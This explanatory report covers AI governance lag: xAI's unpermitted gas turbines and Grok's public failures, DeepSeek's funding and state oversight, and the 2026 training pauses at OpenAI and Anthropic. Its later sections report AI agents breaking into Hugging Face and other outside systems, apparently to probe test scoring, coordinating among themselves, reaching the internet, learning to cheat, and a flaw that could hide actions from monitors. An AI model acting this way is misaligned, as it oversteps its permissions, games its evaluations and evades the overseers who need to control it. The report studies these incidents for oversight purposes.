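xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The local grid could not quickly supply enough electricity, so the company brought in gas turbines. It did the same for a second data centre, Colossus 2, but put the turbines about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, where a different state regulates air pollution.

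| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | xAI begins operating at the first site and goes on to install up to 35 turbines without permits |
| September 2024 | Musk announces that Colossus is running, 122 days after work began |
| 2 July 2025 | The county health department permits 15 turbines at the first site |
| 16 July 2025 | News breaks that environmental groups are appealing against the permit |
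| August–December 2025 | xAI installs at least 27 turbines in Southaven |
| 15 December 2025 | The county's air pollution board upholds the first permit by six votes to one |
| January 2026 | The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejects the view that such turbines are exempt |
| March 2026 | Mississippi permits 41 permanent turbines in Southaven |
| 14 April 2026 | The civil rights organisation NAACP sues over the temporary ones |
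| 19 October 2026 | A federal judge refuses the Justice Department's request to dismiss the suit |
| 30 October 2026 | The judge also refuses xAI's request and finds that the turbines are not "mobile sources" |
| 30 November 2026 | The federal government asks for permission to appeal |

The June 2024 date comes from *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025), by the Southern Environmental Law Center, whose lawyers represent the opponents. The 122 days are Musk's own count. Wittenberg describes the appeal in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines* (2025).

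Regulation of xAI's gas turbines came late because of how local officials read the rules. Collingridge's explanation for late regulation, that nobody yet knows what harm a new technology will do, does not fit here, because the emissions from gas turbines were well known and the Clean Air Act had long required permits for large sources of pollution. In Memphis, more than 30 temporary turbines ran on a 364-day basis, according to the Tri-State Defender. Mississippi's regulator told xAI in 2025 that its trailer-mounted turbines needed no permit because they were "temporary" and "mobile". When the permanent turbines were late, the regulator let some of the temporary ones run for another five months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

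The EPA had contradicted xAI's reading in January, but in June the Justice Department asked the court to end the case. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the department argued the data centre was vital to national security and disclosed that American forces had used a version of Grok in operations in Iran. Judge Debra Brown said these concerns were irrelevant to the question before her. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* explains that she let the government join the case but found that no reading of the Act would let it dismiss a citizens' lawsuit by itself.

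Her October rulings left open whether xAI must pay or stop. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026) reports that she had yet to rule on a request for an order against the turbines. The Mississippi regulator said that it was not a party to the case and that her ruling did not bind it. *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (Setty, 2026) describes the government's latest attempt to end the suit through an appeal.

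At the first site, the governance lag was about 13 months if it ended with the county's permit. In Southaven it had reached 15 months by the second ruling, and the turbines were still running. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) reports that xAI has said it will remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. By then some of them will have run for nearly two years and served their purpose.

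The size of the harm is disputed. According to the complaint, 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which contribute to smog. The NAACP's later figure of more than 5,000 tons probably reflects the larger number of turbines. Both figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the plant could emit, and they don't measure how much pollution people nearby have breathed.

### The case for building fast

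xAI had arrived late in a field where, as OpenAI's founders had concluded in 2017, much of the progress came from larger computers. Some large gas turbines now take more than five years to arrive, so a company that waited for permanent equipment might have had nothing to compete with. The computers also proved valuable to others. Anthropic, a direct rival, agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing.

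xAI said in a statement carried by WREG that its permitted turbines in Memphis would make the plant "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The county said the project met every applicable regulation, and the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, credited the area's "business-friendly regulatory environment". Companies also need to be able to rely on what a regulator tells them. Judge Brown accepted that Mississippi had clearly informed xAI of its position, though she was not obliged to agree with it.

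That defence does not cover the construction work in Southaven. In July 2026 Mississippi's inspectors confirmed that the company had started building on about 30 acres without the permits that protect streams from runoff. La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* reports that the company was cooperating and expected to pay up to $6.1 million. The company receives that much from its contract with Anthropic in less than four hours. Penalties under the Clean Air Act could be larger, at up to about €107,000 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation, the total could exceed €7 million a day.

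### Grok and the safety framework

In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework for managing the risks of its models and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August. The framework covers malicious use, such as help with biological weapons, and loss of control over an AI system. One of its standards concerns a test called MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Although xAI was founded to seek the truth, it set the undemanding goal of a model that lies in fewer than half of the cases.

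Between the draft and the final version, Grok failed twice in public. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation, and promised to publish those instructions, add a review step and monitor the answers around the clock.

In July Grok produced posts on X that praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had restored old instructions telling the chatbot not to be afraid of offending people. The company released its next model, Grok 4, a day after the posts but didn't publish a safety report for another six weeks. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with xAI, criticised the delay.

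The most serious episode began at the end of December 2025, when users of X had Grok edit photographs to undress real women and, in some cases, children. Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He also said he knew of no naked images of minors. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying users, and in mid-January it blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations.

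The framework largely did not cover these failures. It set measurable limits for weapons and dishonesty but none for hateful posts or sexual images, so a company could meet every limit and still harm many people. xAI corrected each fault after it became public, and the corrections may have worked, but nobody inside the company had independent authority to hold back the product beforehand.

SpaceX's investors now share the cost, though they cannot outvote Musk, who controls the product. The company warned in its prospectus that the investigations could close some markets to it, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post. It had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses, partly because of complaints about the images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

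### High-Flyer's chips

Liang and two university classmates traded shares during the 2008 financial crisis and later founded the fund High-Flyer together. The fund chose its trades with mathematical models, and its managers used the profits to buy chips for building better models. In 2021 it spent about 1 billion yuan on a cluster of roughly 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, a year before the United States banned their sale to China. DeepSeek grew out of the fund's AI research unit in 2023, and High-Flyer paid DeepSeek's staff and supplied its machines.

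Liang told the Chinese publication 36Kr that year that venture capitalists wanted a product soon and a way to sell their shares, which did not suit basic research. Without investors, DeepSeek had no revenue targets or launch dates to meet, so its researchers could pursue their own ideas and it could give its models away to the public. The arrangement left DeepSeek dependent on one patron, as OpenAI had been on Musk, and Liang never had to convince a sceptical outsider that his plans were worth the money. Even so, the early results justified the spending.

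### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, from December 2024, gives a training cost of $5.576 million. The calculation multiplies the hours its chips ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
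| Final training to answer questions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version made for China under the American rules. With that many chips, the work would have taken about 57 days. The cost figure leaves out earlier research and failed experiments, as the technical report states. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers, but this was a guess from incomplete information.

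Many people compared DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American laboratories, and fear of cheap competition helped to wipe about $1 trillion off share prices in early 2025. The mistake was mostly the readers', because DeepSeek had said what the figure excluded. Compared with the cost of other single training runs, the figure still suggested that DeepSeek's engineers were unusually efficient.

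### Outside money without votes

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. The Information (2026) reports that it changed its mind after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it. A laboratory with no investors could ignore deadlines but not its competitors' spending. It then raised money twice in five months:

| | First round, June | Second round, reported in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
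| Largest contributors | Liang 20 billion, Tencent 10 billion | Tencent 10 billion, the battery maker CATL 10 billion |
| State money | About 2% | About 27% |
| Liang's stake afterwards | 81.65% | 67.4% |

DeepSeek has not confirmed the sums, but company registry filings support them. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, Tencent and CATL each hold 9.5653% of the partnership through which investors entered the second round. If each paid 10 billion yuan, the round came to about 104.5 billion yuan. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026) also reports the stakes from registry filings.

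The partnership allowed Liang to take the money without giving up votes. It owns 17.265% of DeepSeek, and its members share the profits, but *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the investors have no votes. The managing partner, a company that Liang owns almost entirely, holds only 0.0001% of the partnership. If it votes the partnership's whole stake, Liang directs about 85% of DeepSeek's votes, including his own, which is slightly more than Musk has at SpaceX.

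Investors in the first round also agreed not to sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports, citing people close to the second round, that DeepSeek vetted its investors, gave them little information and refused to negotiate. But Liang may lose some of his freedom. DeepSeek has hired a finance chief and is preparing to list its shares in 2027, and public shareholders may be less patient than he has been.

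### What the Chinese state controls

The state has very little formal control of DeepSeek as a shareholder. The only outside investor known to have votes is a national AI investment fund, which put about 980 million yuan directly into the first round. At a valuation of around 330 billion yuan, that would have bought roughly 0.3% of the company. *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported in May that the first outside money had come from the government, but by the time the round closed, most of the money was private. State-owned companies such as China Mobile put larger sums into the second round but received no votes.

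The Chinese government has power over DeepSeek through regulation. Since August 2023, published rules have required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion, which gives officials a chance to object first. The service's content must uphold "core socialist values". Officials will also have to approve DeepSeek's share listing.

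Reports about travel rest on weaker evidence. In early 2025 American newspapers and websites, citing unnamed people, reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports and that officials had advised AI founders not to visit the United States. No published rule sets out such restrictions for DeepSeek, and an employer might collect passports to protect its own secrets. Liang's meetings with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and President Xi Jinping in February are on record. He attended each as one of a group of guests.

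The American bans on chip exports are public law, and in July 2025 China's internet regulator openly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip it sold there. The following month the *Financial Times* reported, from unnamed sources, that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek had returned to Nvidia's after technical failures. Khaleej Times' *DeepSeek to raise at least $12 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since worked with Huawei on programming tools for Huawei's chips. The partnership would make sense even without official pressure, because American rules cut DeepSeek off from the best chips and it needs another supplier.

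US rules have barred many American investments in Chinese AI since January 2025, and Lazarus reports that China has begun to keep American money out as well. DeepSeek's new backers are overwhelmingly Chinese, which fits these restrictions but could also reflect Liang's preference.

### Open court and private request

In July 2026, remarks widely attributed to Liang about competition between China and the United States spread online. Days later, DeepSeek told prospective investors orally that it was suspending its second funding round, according to Fan and Li (2026), who relied on unnamed sources. The round later resumed and raised twice its original target. Officials may have asked for the delay, or Liang may have wanted the attention to fade, but no public evidence shows which.

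Musk's disputes leave a much fuller public record. The turbines ran and Grok altered the photographs before anyone with authority intervened, but the judge then published her reasons and the company had to disclose the investigations to its shareholders. Even the officials who wanted to protect xAI had to argue in open court, and they lost. A Chinese official who wanted DeepSeek to hold back a model or turn away an investor could ask in advance, and neither the official nor DeepSeek would have to tell the public.

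## The training pauses of 2026: who decided them

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly halted parts of their AI training and testing. AI systems from both companies had got into outside computers without permission, and the companies wanted time to strengthen their safeguards. The companies decided what to stop, when to restart and how much to tell the public, and no government ordered any of the halts.

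### Break-ins during tests

The systems were agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Companies test agents' hacking skills in closed environments, often with safeguards switched off, to learn how dangerous the models could be. In July about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

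At least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its Claude models had gained access to real organisations' systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. By late October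 it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### The halts

Companies train a model in stages. In pretraining, it acquires general abilities by learning to predict huge amounts of text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. OpenAI described its summer halts in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table adds the later halts, up to early December:

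| Who decided | Date and length | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Could an outsider have ordered it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks after the break-in | RL on its latest models meant for release | Other training, and some research under new controls | Hugging Face break-in | No known power |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller training runs and tests | The break-in, and Astra's hacking ability | No known power |
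| OpenAI | 7 August to early September | Parts of Astra's development, and its release | Astra work that met stricter rules | Signs that Astra could attack well-protected systems unaided | Only its sale in the EU |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL | Lower-risk RL | Claude's unauthorised access to outside systems | No known power |
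| OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October | RL and internal use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | A research model reached the internet | No known power |
| OpenAI | Reported 28 September, open-ended | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Existing products | Poor results in safety tests | Only its sale in the EU |
| Anthropic | At least six weeks, November to January 2027 | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller internal research | No incident; a stricter safety standard | No known power |

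No known rule would have let an outsider force Anthropic or OpenAI to continue training. Public shareholders could not have outvoted Anthropic's founders, and Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board.

The September halt has two possible starting dates. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI made the decision on Friday, 25 September, a few hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI counted 11 days up to 1 October, which puts the start around 20 September. OpenAI probably counted from the day it stopped the run in which the model reached the internet. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after resuming training.

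GPT-6.1 Astra was the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. OpenAI dropped the launch on the eve of its developer conference because the new model did worse in safety tests, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s report, summarised in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Reuters' summary adds that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it respected such limits far better than its predecessor.

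### Who gave the orders

In its August and September statements, OpenAI writes "we" throughout and does not name anyone who made the decisions. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk, but OpenAI does not mention the committee in either statement. Anthropic does not mention its Long-Term Benefit Trust in its August report either. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether these internal checks played any part in the decisions.

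OpenAI delayed Astra under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for models with dangerous abilities. OpenAI wrote the rules and judged for itself that Astra might have reached the highest level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the rules by 18 August. The new version may well be stricter, but a company can also relax its own rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause alone. The government did not decide on the delay. An official told reporters that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the White House of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

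OpenAI's most precise rule concerns individual training runs. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff therefore have a clear duty to act, but they still answer to OpenAI.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

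OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the Hugging Face break-in. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. It gave them more than a thousand full records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI also limited the researchers to studying the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to fix the problems. They could describe the terms of their work freely, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. METR states that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

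METR admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings. An accident investigator with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about being invited back, and could also have examined whether OpenAI's repairs were good enough to justify restarting. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported that, in a separate review, they had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

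### What the law allowed

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission had no clear power to stop the training of an unreleased model in California. It could have acted against Astra or GPT-6.1 Astra once OpenAI offered them to Europeans. The July break-in took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

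The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers and competition. On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The FTC can demand records and take action against a company that misleads the public, for example about its safety practices. In 2021 it ended a case against the photo app company Everalbum by ordering it to delete face recognition models built with customers' pictures. To stop a training run within days, the FTC would instead have had to persuade a federal judge that the run probably broke the law, and no American law sets a safety standard for training runs.

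California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, has required the largest developers since January 2026 to publish their safety rules and follow them, and to report certain serious incidents to the state within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but the law does not let him order a halt to training. His powers over charities give him more influence over OpenAI, but he would still have to go to court. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of these pauses. Congress could give a regulator the power to order a halt. By August lawmakers had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which Rep. Lieu's office publicised, but it was still a bill and gave nobody the right to intervene that summer.

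President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. They signed it during OpenAI's September halt, two days before training resumed, and it gave no official the right to delay the restart. If an auditor finds a danger that a company has missed, the company still decides what to do about it.

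The governance lag for training was therefore still growing in early December, almost five months after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Slowing down together

In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI laboratories signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). Critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would protect them from competitors, and thought the signatories were naive about China. They also asked why people who ran the laboratories needed Washington to stop work they could stop themselves.

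In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that more capable agents could do far more damage than those that attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out the steps he proposed. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with China while continuing to restrict its access to advanced chips.

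Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The second step depends on other companies and on governments, partly because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Anthropic had already argued, when it dropped its pledge, that a pause helps nobody if rivals carry on. That argument is less convincing for short pauses, since both companies had each stopped some work alone for several weeks and were still among the leaders.

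Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. According to ETV Bharat, he pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns. A company can hold back its own product without an agreement, but this doesn't protect against a company that releases one anyway. Trump rejected a slowdown more bluntly. CBS News quotes him as saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and AP reports that he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Amodei's second and third steps could make little progress without government support.

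In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that laboratories agree not to build models above a certain level of ability until they could monitor them better. One of his proposed measures is perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which. Exame points out that each laboratory uses different data, and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining score. A company could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity alone and still build a more dangerous agent. Pachocki recommends combining several measures. No company had agreed to a limit when he published the proposal.

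### Amodei's proposals for a law

Amodei returned to the subject on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's share offering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now wants the law to limit its speed. Under his proposals, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new leading model, and authorities could block training or internal use as well as public release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). This would give people time to study each model before companies used it to build the next.

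Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. It may use the new model for safety and security research during the wait. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. This may be right, though Amodei also described the wait as a first step and said Anthropic might lengthen it.

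His announcement that Anthropic had postponed pretraining drew more attention. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called six weeks substantial because American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, the delay could erase about an eighth to a quarter of Anthropic's lead over China. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety work, with more than 100 others to follow, and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

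Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough to start. The company had also told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, listing it as a risk. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but a major stock index was adding the company that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

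Zvi Mowshowitz argues more broadly in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's "race to the top" works best if the company leads, but that leading also pushes others to build powerful systems faster. He considers this a bad trade because he believes even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

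### Naming the person who can stop it

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop the work in time, and to answer for it if they fail to act. By this standard, METR did not control anything at OpenAI, since it could investigate and warn but not stop a training run. The paper does not ask anyone to slow down.

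Rosenbacke and colleagues want every laboratory to answer three questions in public:

1. Which person inside the laboratory has the power to refuse, and who is accountable for an approval?
2. Which outsider reviews the decision, and what power does that reviewer have to act on an objection?
3. What will the laboratory do if AI develops new AI too quickly for people to review the work?

A satisfactory answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that someone has used or tested. OpenAI's August statement partly qualifies because the company had used its power to stop and an outsider could check the 30-minute limit, but the company named nobody as responsible.

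Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three measures. A named person would sign each important decision, with objections recorded beforehand. An outside supervisor would have authority to stop the work. Each laboratory would publish how long it takes to build its systems and how long to check them. Anthropic's experience earlier in 2026 shows why the last measure could be useful. By spring the company was creating reinforcement learning tasks faster than it could review them. In April it froze changes to its production tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks.

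A laboratory could publish its answers immediately without revealing technical secrets or falling behind its rivals. The outside supervisor would come later, first by contract and then by law. Rosenbacke and colleagues support this order with a collection of fifty older safeguards, such as football referees and automatic halts on stock exchanges. Almost all of them began when one party adopted a single rule on its own. But safeguards that failed early are less likely to appear in such a collection, so it does not show how often a first step leads to further safeguards. A named person who approves a dangerous training run may regret it afterwards, but naming that person does not give anyone the power to overrule the decision.

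### Did self-restraint work?

Defenders of the companies can point out that both stopped valuable work without a court order, and sometimes before anything had gone wrong outside the companies. Anthropic undid three days of training in February after seeing signs that a model was learning to cheat. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% more computing power for the work it covers. During the September halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had exploited before resuming training. A regulator writing rules in advance might not have anticipated those flaws.

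The safeguards from the first halt were less successful. OpenAI restarted its largest RL run on 28 August, after judging that its new requirements were in place. About three weeks later, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company had to stop again. OpenAI detected and contained the incident, which suggests that its monitoring had improved, but it had been too confident in August. An outside inspector might also have missed the error, but OpenAI did not have to convince one before restarting.

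The halts were also short and did not happen together. OpenAI's two broad halts lasted about 25 days in total. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during the second one, and OpenAI had been training again for weeks when Anthropic postponed its next model. By contrast, the biologists' moratorium of 1974 stopped the same experiments in every laboratory at once, and the biologists' main funder could later enforce the rules that replaced it. METR estimated in November that, despite several halts, Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

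The evidence suggests that self-restraint worked only when, and for as long as, the companies chose it. The halts made some systems safer, but each lasted only until the company was satisfied with its own repairs. OpenAI expects that more halts will be necessary. Anthropic says it will extend its current delay if its safeguards are not good enough by January. Since October, METR has been able to examine Anthropic's models and safety practices from inside the company. It could contradict Anthropic if the company restarted too early, but it could not prevent the restart.
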